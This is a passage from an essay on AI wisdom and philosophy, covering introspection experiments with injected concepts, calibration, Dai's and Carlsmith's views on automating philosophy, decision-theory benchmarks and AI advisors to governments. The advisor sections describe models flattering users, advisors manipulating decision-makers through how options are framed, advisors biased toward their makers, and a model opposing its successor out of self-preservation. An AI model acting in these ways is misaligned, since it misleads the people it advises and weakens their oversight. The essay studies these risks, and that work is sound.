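This would take calibration with resolution, as the 100 patients show. A model that is right about 80 of them could report 80% confidence every time and be calibrated, but like Ann's daily 20% chance of rain, its reports would have no resolution, so they wouldn't show which patients to ask about. If it instead reported 90% for the ordinary patients and 40% for the unusual ones, its reports would show that it should consult a colleague who is right about 70% of the unusual ones.

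The model also has to act on what it knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that psychologists usually treat metacognition as a loop between monitoring and control, while AI researchers use the word more loosely, sometimes just for confidence scores. According to *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), earlier research mostly measured or improved models' confidence signals and seldom used them to guide reasoning. The paper uses a model's judgements, made before and after each attempt, to decide whether the model should try again or stop.

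*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) makes a similar distinction between answering correctly and knowing which answers are correct. A model that gets fewer answers right but flags its errors accurately is often more useful than a more accurate model that doesn't. The paper also describes two games that Ackerman devised in 2025 to test whether models use their confidence strategically. Ackerman found only limited metacognition, which varied with the context.

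For questions with a right answer, then, most of Daphne's wisdom consists of calibration and resolution about herself, the same about her colleagues, and the habit of acting on both. Researchers can already score the first two, which helps anyone who wants a clear target.

Johnson and colleagues give another example that doesn't fit this description. Willa's children are arguing bitterly about money, and she persuades them to compromise for now and put their relationship first. She can be calibrated about whether they will still be speaking in five years. But no outcome will show whether she gave the right weight to the relationship and the money, so her confidence in that judgement can't be calibrated. Perspectival metacognition matters most in cases like hers, where calibration helps only in part.

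### What models can report about their own states

Calibration concerns only how often a model is right, but to explain an answer, the model also needs some information about how it reached that answer. Researchers have begun to test whether models have this information by changing a model's internal state and asking it what it detects.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect a concept inserted into their own processing. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, while it responded to a request such as "Tell me about dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for "dust", then added that pattern to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best,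 noticing and naming the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective settings. In 100 trials without an injected thought, the publicly released models never claimed to detect one.

Lindsey set a demanding standard for introspection. A model's report must be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and not simply be inferred from the model's earlier words. The model must also register the state in some way before reporting it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it says "I am thinking about love", it may only have finished the sentence with that word. So Lindsey asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. He had only indirect evidence that the models registered their states before reporting them.

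Opus 4.1 did much better when the prompt prepared it for the question. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They varied the layer at which they injected the concept and counted only coherent replies.

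| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Claimed a detection when there was no injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models often detected that something had happened without identifying what. Their wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words with no clear connection to the injected concept. Qwen usually took longer when it named the right concept, as if it had inferred the answer from the words its output was drifting towards.

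Some of the detections are doubtful too. In 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen also reported feeling as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think the models introspect to some extent, because Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with any of these false claims at the layers they relied on.

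Researchers disagree about how far this evidence goes:

- *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes the objection that models may only be detecting an anomaly, since they can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a manipulation of their input.
- *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports a causal link. Its experiments change a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and the model's reports follow the changes.
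- In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour, and researchers could train the model to name the state without error. But no method of asking produced reports of it beyond what matched controls produced, except for one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detect injections best when they answer as the assistant that developers trained them to be, which suggests that the ability comes largely from post-training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make good decisions long before they could report faithfully on them, and the ability to report then appeared suddenly. A developer who rewarded only correct pairs of strategy and answer might therefore withhold credit for much of training from good decisions that the model couldn't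 yet describe.

### If self-reports are reconstructions

People may not observe their own reasoning either. Chater argues that the mind is "flat", with no hidden reasons to look into. On this view, people who explain a decision look at what they did and infer a likely cause, much as an outside observer would. Johnson and colleagues don't choose between this view and the more traditional one, on which people can observe at least some of their own strategies. Training could make an AI's explanations more faithful if the traditional view also holds for AI, but only more useful if the flat view does.

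Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a model can misattribute its own output. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and then asked the model about it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations just before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have consulted its earlier internal state rather than only inferring its intention from its behaviour, but Lindsey had planted that state.

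A reconstruction can still be useful. If Daphne says that she defers to anyone who knows a patient's history better, her colleagues can hold her to that rule, and she may follow it more consistently afterwards. But the reconstruction is less useful as evidence of how she made this particular decision, which is what Delaney wanted people to be able to check.

A system that detects that something is wrong, but can't say what, can still pause, look for more information or hand the case to a person. The experiments on injected concepts suggest that detecting a problem may be easier for models than identifying it. However, researchers planted the anomalies in those experiments, and a model that detects a planted concept may not detect its own ignorance about a patient.

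People can also test a stated reason without trusting the system's view of itself. Suppose a model defers to the junior colleague and says it did so because he knows the patient's history. Researchers could run the case again with a colleague who has never met the patient. If the model still defers, the history probably wasn't the reason. This test works when the reason is a fact that someone can change, but not when the model says it weighed everyone's interests fairly, because then there is no single fact to change.

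## Automating philosophy

Cotton-Barratt asked for essays on philosophy as well as wisdom because some decisions depend on answers that nobody can observe. Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI system and wants to delete them to make room for a newer model. Deleting them might be a terrible wrong if they are conscious, but keeping them would waste money and electricity if they aren't. The company could record every number the system computes and still not know whether the copies are conscious, because people who study consciousness disagree about which measurements would settle the question.

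People face the same difficulty when they judge how much harm today is justified by a benefit to later generations, and perhaps when they decide whether to cooperate with agents too far away for any message to reach. Cotton-Barratt thought research on automation could lead to AI that is better at philosophy, or help people agree on which parts of thinking they shouldn't hand over to AI.

### Wei Dai's worry

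Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, has written about the problem since 2010. He came to it by asking where each subject he admired came from. He went from science to probability theory, and then to decision theory, which studies how to choose rationally. Decision theory seemed to come from the work of philosophers, so he turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.

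In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai wondered why almost nobody else was trying to make sure that AI would be competent at philosophy. He described the positions of four people he knew, none of which reassured him. One expected the first very powerful AI to make it possible to copy human minds into computers, and the copies could then do the philosophy. Another had an idea they were fairly sure would work but were too busy to write up. The third occasionally thought about the problem while working on other things, and the fourth considered it important but believed they were better suited to a different part of AI safety.

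*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) raises the concern that philosophy will fall behind other fields, much as the image generators of the time were good at most things but drew hands with four or six fingers. If AI made science and technology advance ten times as fast as before and philosophy only five times as fast, four years would bring forty years' worth of inventions but only twenty years' worth of thinking about what to do with them. The comparison may even be too optimistic, since most people can spot an extra finger but not a subtle mistake in an argument about consciousness.

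Dai has also suggested why philosophy is slow. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he likened it to an endless debate of arguments, counterarguments and replies to the counterarguments. He suspected that it has a high computational complexity, meaning that the work grows very quickly with the size of the problem. For example, if every argument has three plausible replies, a debate five rounds deep contains 243 lines of argument, and one ten rounds deep contains 59,049. A computer ten times as fast could then search only about two rounds deeper.

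Dai would like a theory of how philosophical reasoning *ought* to work, just as decision theory is about how people ought to choose, not how they do. He explained why in the discussion below *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. People do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy, so an AI that merely copied them would copy their mistakes. A theory that people found convincing would also give them grounds to trust the AI that followed it.

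### When a good record doesn't help

Anthony DiGiovanni made a related argument in 2025. He imagines an AI that wants what people want and has become as good as possible at everything with objective feedback. Two copies of it discuss acausal trade, the kind of bargaining that Cotton-Barratt used as an example. One copy estimates a probability of 0.213 that distant superintelligences with very different goals make decisions the way it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that number. The first replies that those principles have produced good Brier scores and good results in many other situations. But this is a reason to trust them only if what worked in those situations should guide it in this one, and the second copy asks for the grounds for that principle too. They consider following an idealised version of their developers' views, but find that they don't know what "idealised"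 means.

DiGiovanni calls the dialogue a caricature, but he does claim that some concepts help define what counts as a catastrophic mistake, and that nobody can objectively check views about them. His examples include the standards for good philosophy, what makes a belief rational, what kinds of things are real, how to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of, and what to do when unsure which theory of rationality is true. The last quickly becomes circular. Someone who can't decide between two theories of rational belief might try to give each a probability, but would need a theory of rational belief to choose the probabilities.

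DiGiovanni thinks people can't leave all these questions for AI systems to work out later, even before the systems do anything irreversible, because the first systems people rely on will already have attitudes to the questions, and those attitudes will influence later systems. Even a sensible-looking precaution can cause trouble. For example, an AI might commit itself to whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, and define "wiser" in terms of the probabilities it started with. If it later concluded that rational belief doesn't work through such probabilities, it would still be bound by the old definition.

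DiGiovanni leaves open how much of this people need to settle in advance. But the argument shows that even an excellent record on checkable questions, which is the best evidence of truthfulness and calibration, is weak evidence of how a system will handle questions that can't be checked.

### Whether philosophy is just another science

Timothy Williamson, formerly the Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, has a much more ordinary view of philosophy, which *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) applies to AI. Williamson regards philosophy as a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. In his view, its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another, and it progresses through small contributions by thousands of researchers rather than through a few visionaries. If he is right, an AI that can do research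 in physics and mathematics should also be able to do it in philosophy, and many copies could work on small parts of a problem at the same time. The post presents this view to make it better known, but its writer thinks, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be correct.

Readers raised objections that favour Dai. One was that mathematics has formal models of good reasoning in logic and set theory. Science has at least a rough one in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from data that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. Philosophy has nothing comparable, which is odd if it is a science like the rest. Another reader pointed out that geometers can agree on what a point is and then prove theorems, whereas philosophers always have to study their own categories too.

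The lack of a formal model doesn't rule out automating philosophy, since language models learned to write good prose without one. But they had an enormous amount of good prose to learn from, and people can quickly tell whether a paragraph reads well. It is unclear whether philosophy offers anything similar.

One commenter on Dai's 2023 post argued that people reason badly over long chains of abstract steps unless they regularly test themselves against reality, and said that building a company had cleared up more of their own confusion than reading ever had. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify. The commenter answered that it had improved their practical decisions and their understanding of their own values, and compared institutions and new technology to the particle accelerators that physicists build to get evidence about nature. This is good advice for becoming wiser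 in everyday matters, but it's hard to see how running a company would help anyone work out whether a million deleted copies had been conscious.

The same commenter suspected that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, and that people make things up according to their background. Another reader concluded that the problem would remain even then, because if there is no right method for a cleverer system to discover, people have to decide which methods they themselves endorse before they hand the work over.

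### Questions with the answers held back

An experiment in the "science of philosophy" that Cotton-Barratt suggested could test whether a model finds a known answer that has been held back from it. In the late nineteenth century the logician Gottlob Frege tried to build arithmetic on rules that let almost any condition define a collection. In 1901 Bertrand Russell thought of the collection of all collections that don't contain themselves. It contains itself if and only if it doesn't, so Frege's rules lead to a contradiction. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before 1901, give it Frege's rules and ask whether they are sound, repeating the question a hundred times under each of several instructions. If the model found the flaw in 40 runs when told to look for counterexamples and in 5 when told to write a balanced essay, that would be some evidence that looking for counterexamples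 helps models do philosophy.

As with forecasts of past events, the model must not have seen the answer. Training only on old texts ensures this but provides much less data, so the model would probably be weaker than current ones.

A more serious problem is that Frege's case is unusual in having a proof. In 1963 Edmund Gettier attacked the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In a well-known case like his, someone looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief about the time is justified and true, but most philosophers would deny that she *knows* the time. A model trained on texts from before 1963 might come up with such a case, but the "held-back answer" would then be the agreement of later philosophers, who could be wrong.

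Questions with settled answers may also be atypical. One reply to Dai proposed that "philosophy" is our name for subjects without agreed criteria of success, and that a subject stops being called philosophy once it has them. If so, every question researchers could use for a test is one that turned out to be tractable, and a method that does well on those questions might still fail on consciousness or ethics. Saad, who judged the competition, nevertheless wanted more datasets and tests of this kind, along with small demonstrations of philosophical errors that could lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems. Reading the entries had strengthened his belief that grand theoretical insights into automating philosophy would be extremely hard to find, and had made him more hopeful about narrower work.

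### Maps of what philosophers have written

Much of that narrower work doesn't require AI to do philosophy. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Philosophy's Digital Future*, one of the runners-up summarised by AI Impacts, proposes that AI read the papers in PhilPapers, a large database of philosophical writing, and map each one by its contribution and citations. The resulting "PhilMap" would show the main divisions in a debate and which objections nobody has answered. Chappell hopes this would change what philosophers get credit for, because anyone could see whether a paper filled a real gap. He would combine it with a system in which philosophers publish first and colleagues review the work afterwards, so that journals no longer act as gatekeepers.

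Maximilian Noichl's essay *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* starts from what language models can already do reliably, which he describes as language tasks of medium complexity, repeated many thousands of times. He doubted that models like those of 2024 would soon write philosophy good enough to interest us, but sorting papers suited them well. In a pilot study, he used automated tools to map some of the literature on the philosophy of AI. Saad considered this a proof of concept for Chappell's idea. Nguyen liked both projects but thought Chappell's wasn't especially relevant to making advanced AI go well.

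People can also check a map against the papers it describes. Mistakes could still do harm. If the system missed one reply among thousands of papers, the map would show an objection as unanswered, and someone might spend a year answering it again. But that is an ordinary factual error, so truthfulness is a good target for a system that makes maps.

Manley thought it was better to use AI to help people think than to build systems that reach philosophical conclusions for them. He noted that a system can help people think without being wise or philosophical itself. The entries had made him more optimistic that systems could reach such conclusions, but also more hesitant about whether people should want them to. Jimmy Alfonso Licon, another runner-up, had no such doubts. He argued that people have handed tasks to others for thousands of years, so philosophers who really care about finding deep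 truths should help to build artificial philosophers that will one day surpass them.

### Drawing conclusions from scattered premises

Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel tried to identify an ability that an artificial philosopher would need, and called it cross-context deduction. A language model can use its context, the text it is currently processing, and what it absorbed during training. Deduction is easiest when all the premises are in the context. But suppose one training document states that all the drugs in some family thin the blood, and an unrelated one states that a certain new drug belongs to that family. When a patient asks whether the new drug is safe to take before surgery, the model has to combine the two facts by itself.

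Popper and von Stengel argued that this is probably the hardest kind of inference for language models and that philosophy especially needs it. A philosopher might notice, for instance, that a common view about punishment and a common view about free will can't both be true, although few people who write about one discuss the other. They also proposed benchmarks for this ability and ways to train it.

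Manley doubted that philosophy is especially deductive. Philosophers can usually put the same argument in either form:

- **Deductive:** Every system that broadcasts information throughout itself in a certain way is conscious. This AI does so. Therefore it is conscious.
- **Inductive:** The creatures we are sure are conscious broadcast information in this way. This AI does so too. Therefore it is probably conscious.

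In the deductive version, the conclusion follows with certainty from a premise that nobody is certain of. In the inductive version, the premises are less doubtful, but the conclusion might be false even if they are true. A model perfect at deduction would be no closer to knowing whether the AI is conscious. Manley also found that the entry used "context" to mean a field of inquiry for people but the input text for models. People may need to connect distant fields to do philosophy, but it doesn't follow that models have to connect facts that are missing from their input.

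Nguyen enjoyed the entry but guessed that better cross-context deduction would advance dangerous capabilities by more than the gain to philosophy could justify. A model that can connect a theory of punishment with a theory of free will could also combine harmless-looking facts from separate documents into instructions for a weapon. General skill at inference is therefore a poor candidate for differential development, and a map of the literature is a better one.

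### What the experiments measure

The most useful experiments on models' philosophical reasoning concern decision theory, partly because AI systems may soon face its puzzles in practice. In Newcomb's problem, the classic puzzle, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

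Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would give you the best news about the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $900,000 on average, while those who take both get $101,000. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The money is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than you would have got by taking only the closed one. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, about 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Dai cites the popularity of taking both as a sign that people often can't recognise good philosophy, though this assumes that taking both is wrong, which is the point in dispute.

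An AI system that deals with copies of itself is in a similar position. Suppose two systems each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory always recommends defecting, because a system can't influence the other's choice and scores more by defecting whatever the other does. Evidential decision theory's recommendation depends on how similar the two systems are. In the table, a similar system makes the same choice and a dissimilar one chooses at random.

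| Probability that the other system decides the same way | Expected points for cooperating | Expected points for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.213 | 1.82 | 2.57 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.85 | 1.20 |

DiGiovanni's AI would defect at its estimate of 0.213, but would cooperate at any estimate above about 0.43. Nothing could show which estimate was right when the other party is too distant to observe.

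In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, Nguyen and colleagues published a dataset of questions about problems like these. Some questions test a model's capabilities and have answers that all decision theorists accept, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case. Others test its attitudes by asking what to do when the theories disagree. The researchers tested models from several companies and found that attitudes varied widely between models but were consistent across types of question. More capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory more.

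That correlation is hard to interpret. It would be good evidence for evidential decision theory if skill at the uncontroversial questions made models better judges of the controversial ones. It could also come from the texts the better models learned from, or from how their developers trained them. The capability questions have correct answers to score models against, while the attitude questions only show what a model prefers.

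Comparisons with human philosophers have a different limitation, which is that they can measure resemblance rather than the quality of the arguments. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to Dennett himself and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on his work picked out the real answer 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This was impressive for a model from 2020, but the model would have done worse on this test if it had given better arguments than Dennett's in a style unlike his, because the experts would easily have told them apart.

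In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, people rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings show which advice people prefer, but they can't settle whether that advice is better, which is what philosophers would want to know.

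Academic philosophers have begun to use these tools. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (Leiter Reports, 2026), the philosopher Dan Kaufman noted that colleagues had spent the past year discussing several researchers who embrace AI in their work.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

If nobody can check the answers, one alternative is to aim for the kind of philosophy that people would approve of after thinking it over. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on the values of Anthropic's Claude models, defended this target in a personal capacity in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). He connects philosophy with out-of-distribution generalisation, which is how a system behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on. Philosophers similarly start with firm intuitions about familiar cases of a concept such as knowledge or dishonesty,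 propose a principle that fits them, test it on strange cases, and then revise either the principle or the intuitions. They hope to reach reflective equilibrium, in which the two fit together.

AI systems will constantly have to extend human concepts to new cases, because advanced AI will put both them and us in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do this. For example, whether it's acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments might depend on how people happen to reason from their values. People may care that AI continues *their* way of reasoning, even if they can't describe it. He therefore calls the target "human-like" philosophy, and compares teaching it to bringing someone up in a culture.

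Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. A superintelligent AI would know how people would extend a concept, probably better than they do. He is more concerned about whether it would reason that way. Jacob Sparks had made a similar distinction in his competition essay, arguing that current systems may make morally correct decisions without being able to step back from their own motives and judge them. Carlsmith still thinks capability matters in the near future, because people will want philosophical help from AI long before it is superintelligent.

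Unlike Dai, Carlsmith thinks people can survive most philosophical mistakes. We make them constantly, about everything from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a particular remark was dishonest. It doesn't take subtle philosophy to condemn the worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives. And when an AI is unsure about a hard case, it can often ask.

Carlsmith would prefer to build AI that is merely safe and useful first, and then use its help with the harder philosophical questions. His main exception is manipulation. A system that is good enough to help is probably good enough to manipulate, so the question of what counts as manipulation can't wait. Suppose an AI advisor can predict that a minister will approve a dam if she hears about the electricity first, and reject it if she first hears about the villages it will flood. The advisor has to mention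 one of them first. It can't get neutral guidance by asking her which order she would consider manipulative, because the way it words that question will influence her answer too. In other cases there may be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated for any person to understand.

He also acknowledges that AI may be harder to train in philosophy than in other subjects with poor feedback. Researchers can practise long-range forecasting on short-range forecasts and try out safety arguments on systems that pose little danger. Ethics has no easier version in which the right answer eventually becomes known. Even so, he thinks that good examples, better evaluation and help from AI would allow real progress now.

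One reply, which links to Dai's earlier posts as the writer's own, lists five difficulties. Feedback from people is slow and expensive, and has no trustworthy foundation. Human judgement may fail when a very capable system optimises for approval. Methods that use AI to help people supervise AI have been underwhelming so far, and face special problems with philosophy. A system might appear philosophically competent while lacking important parts of what human philosophers do. Finally, much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers contradict one another. Developers then seem to have to either impose their own tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce the whole mixture, and Dai finds neither acceptable.

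This last problem has already appeared on a small scale. A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* writes that ChatGPT seems to reason like an analytic philosopher by default, and that their friends in the continental tradition, which is more common in France and Germany, dislike this. The commenter adds that if someone built an AI that was superhuman at philosophy, people from every tradition would hope that it belonged to theirs.

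Whether people would endorse a piece of philosophy depends partly on how much they think about it first. A few centuries ago, most people would have found it absurd for an AI to conclude that eating meat is wrong, and raters would have trained the view out of it. Forethought discussed this danger in a podcast episode, warning that selecting against conclusions people find weird could lock in something mediocre. Carlsmith's target avoids the danger only if "on reflection" means much more than a rater's first impression, and the further it moves from first impressions, the less data there is to train on. Another reader warned against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of good philosophy, since some philosophers reject the method.

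Carlsmith and Dai agree on most of the difficulties but differ mainly on whether people will be able to correct early systems' mistakes. If they can, Carlsmith's order of work is sensible, because a wrong answer about consciousness can be corrected the next year. If early attitudes carry over from each generation of AI to its successors, as DiGiovanni expects, or if people lose the ability to notice errors, then asking AI for help later could entrench the errors. Dai initially thought that by the time AI was better than people at most things but not at philosophy, it would be too late to stop. He later saw one narrow way to avoid this, in which AI systems realise they are bad at philosophy and understand what follows from that. He expects them to lack this ability by default too, though he thinks it may be somewhat easier to teach than philosophy.

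## AI advisors for people who make large decisions

Manley preferred AI that improves human thinking to AI that is wise on people's behalf. A system can improve people's thinking without being wise itself. In closing comments that AI Impacts published, he said he expected systems that support people's reasoning to be more useful for alignment, where he thought people most need AI's help. He thought systems that reason about human values in steps people can follow might be an exception.

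Most proposals for AI advisors also aim to improve human thinking. An AI advisor gives advice, but people still decide and act. Suppose a volcano on an island begins to rumble, and a minister has to decide whether to evacuate. A search tool would find reports of earlier eruptions and leave her to draw conclusions, while an autonomous agent would order the ferries itself. An advisor would compare evacuating now with waiting a week, recommend one, and point out that the only harbour lies in the path of the lava.

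In practice, the boundaries between tools, advisors and agents are less firm. A search tool that puts three reports at the top of a list is already giving some advice. If the minister approves every recommendation within seconds, her approval is a formality and her advisor is in effect an agent.

### From summaries to the whole discussion

Acharya and Gertz-Billingsley noticed that governments have been slow to adopt advanced AI, partly because they doubt its reliability. They supposed that developers would gradually fix the known faults, and concluded that a good AI advisor to government should then answer both the questions officials asked and the ones they should have asked.

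One proposal is for organisations that already advise governments, such as the research institute RAND, to start building AI advisors now and give them a larger role as AI improves. At first an AI advisor would mostly summarise experts' views, so a minister might learn where her volcanologists disagree. Later it could redirect the conversation, for instance by pointing out that nobody has mentioned the harbour. Eventually AI systems might supply most of the expert discussion themselves. The early summaries are easy to check, because the volcanologists can correct mistakes. By the last stage, few experts may still follow the discussion closely enough to notice them. Nguyen agreed that governments should adopt cheap tools for better decisions, but she found the proposal too vague to help them much in doing so.

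Other designs are more modest. *Designing Artificial Wisdom* proposes a forecasting AI that helps people and organisations compare decisions. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes tools for everyone, including recommendation systems trained to show people what they would approve of in the long run rather than what keeps them scrolling.

Leong relies more on the people in the system. His "wisdom explosion" would involve both people and AI, within one organisation or across several that work together. He counts on the people as a safeguard because foolish operators would get less out of such a system, which should therefore help responsible groups more than reckless ones. He concedes that this protection weakens as AI becomes more capable, because a strong system could tell careless users what to ask.

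People can lose control of a decision even when they make the final choice. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a dilemma. People who face complicated choices without help may be too overwhelmed to act on their own purposes, but if they accept help, the system's designers can steer them through the way the system presents the options. For example, a minister may feel that she chose freely between two plans without knowing that the system discarded a third.

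### Advice against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion

Goldhaber expects trustworthy advisors to warn people against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion if it is dangerous, and sketches two ways the warning could take effect.

In one scenario, everyone has an advisor that serves their considered interests. People learn that they stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion and that nearly everyone else has received similar advice. That makes it easier to speak up, and a large majority turns against the AI race. In another scenario, governments use the advisors. Each power may be tempted to sabotage its rivals' AI before one of them gains a decisive lead, and Goldhaber thinks leaders would make fewer fatal mistakes if they all understood the strategic situation.

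A simple game with invented numbers shows what the advice would have to change. Two countries each choose to pause or race.

| Result for one country | If it thinks winning the race is safe | If it thinks winning is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other pauses | 5 | 3 |
| Both pause | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses and the other races | 0 | 0 |

A country that thinks winning is safe does better by racing, whatever the other does. A country that thinks winning is dangerous does better by pausing if the other pauses too. If the probability that the other pauses is p, pausing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so the country should pause when p is above one half. For both to pause, each country needs to believe that winning is dangerous and that the other probably agrees. Shared methods help with the second belief. If one country's advisor plays down the danger,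 that country races, and the other has no reason to pause, however good its own advisor is.

The AI systems Dai imagines, which recognise that they are bad at philosophy, might also help people arrange a pause. Another argument is that a model has its own reason to oppose a successor, since the company will discard it when the successor arrives. But if self-preservation were the motive, people would have to discount the model's warnings.

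All these proposals assume that leaders will consult an advisor, that it will tell them things they don't want to hear, that they will trust it to the right degree, and that they will act on what they learn.

### What governments ask AI to do now

Leaders may not want advice when it could make a difference. According to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Definitions digital and distance on AI and policymaking*, elections encourage short-term thinking, new ministers bring new priorities, and officials sometimes look for evidence to support a policy that politicians have already chosen. A minister who consults an advisor at that stage wants help justifying the choice. The foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, also fears that AI could favour whatever is easy to measure. On the island, an AI advisor might count ferry seats and overlook farmers who will hide because they doubt they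 will ever be allowed back.

Most documented government use of AI falls far short of strategic advice. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* lists better decisions and forecasts among the possible benefits but describes progress in government as limited. UNDP's *Exploring the potential of AI to usher in a new governance paradigm* (2025) describes many uses of generative AI in Asia and the Pacific as pilots or as belonging to a single department. UNDP found few examples with evidence over time, mostly from Singapore, South Korea and well-funded Chinese provinces.

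The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* examined US state and local governments that use AI to transcribe audio, summarise policies and determine who is eligible for benefits, and concluded that these tools can make work more stressful and decisions worse. Even summarising, the first stage of Acharya and Gertz-Billingsley's plan, can therefore go wrong. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a smaller effort, experiments with prompts for policy recommendations that were meant to let the public take more part in making policy.

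The most troubling example is only an allegation. *Artificial intelligence in government*, a reference article, reports that the plaintiffs in a 2026 lawsuit accuse the US Department of Government Efficiency of using ChatGPT to flag and cancel humanities grants, over some objections from officials at the agency responsible. If they are right, an office meant to cut spending used AI to choose the cuts, and the people who knew the grants couldn't stop it. An AI advisor that raised the same objections might also have been overruled.

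### Flattery

An advisor is most useful when it disagrees with the person asking, but language models tend to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. Leong explains in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* that this is a particular problem for wisdom because questions about what is wise usually reveal what the person already thinks. A model that learns from people's ratings can therefore learn to repeat their opinions back to them. For example, "Isn't it too early to evacuate?" reveals far more about the asker's opinion than "How many ferries are there?"

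Flattery makes an advisor's approval nearly useless as evidence that a plan is good. Suppose half of the minister's plans are good, and an honest advisor approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Its approval raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 80%. A flattering advisor approves 95% of the good plans and 85% of the bad ones, so its approval raises the chance only to 53%. If the minister can't tell which kind of advisor she has, she may be 80% confident in a plan that has only a 53% chance of being good.

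People don't necessarily trust an advisor less because it flatters them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a decision about donating money after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more sycophantic than the human advisors, but also more rational, trustworthy and convincing. The chatbots also shared more facts than the human advisors, and gave opinions and justified their recommendations more often.

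An advisor can also be biased in favor of its maker. Goldhaber fears that companies developing AI have a strong incentive to make their advisors subtly dismissive of catastrophic risks, the subject on which he most wants honest advice. He also expects many groups to advertise their AI as truthful, which would make it hard to identify the systems that really are.

### How much weight advice deserves

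Research on advice from algorithms has produced mixed results. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes experiments in which people stopped relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still outperformed humans, and others in which people preferred algorithmic advice. People's responses also depend on the subject of the advice and whether they know its source. In a 2019 experiment, a chatbot sold as well as professional salespeople, but sales fell when it disclosed that it was a machine.

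The right amount of trust depends on who makes larger errors. Suppose the minister estimates that the evacuation would take 60 hours, the system estimates 40, and from past exercises she knows that her typical error is 20 hours and the system's is 10. If the errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight on the system's estimate is

20² / (20² + 10²) = 400 / 500 = 0.8

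She should therefore expect the evacuation to take 44 hours. The table shows the typical error under four policies.

| What the minister does | Typical error, in hours |
|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 20.0 |
| Takes the average of the two estimates | 11.2 |
| Adopts the system's estimate | 10.0 |
| Gives the system a weight of 80% | 8.9 |

Here, averaging the two estimates is worse than deferring to the system. The best policy still gives the minister's estimate some weight, because her errors partly cancel the system's. If both had relied on the same outdated road map, combining their estimates would help less.

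The calculation also changes when she knows something the system doesn't. If a ferry has broken down, she should tell the system, or correct its estimate herself, before combining that estimate with her own. People don't do this reliably. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* cites research in which decision-makers with private information weighed AI advice naively.

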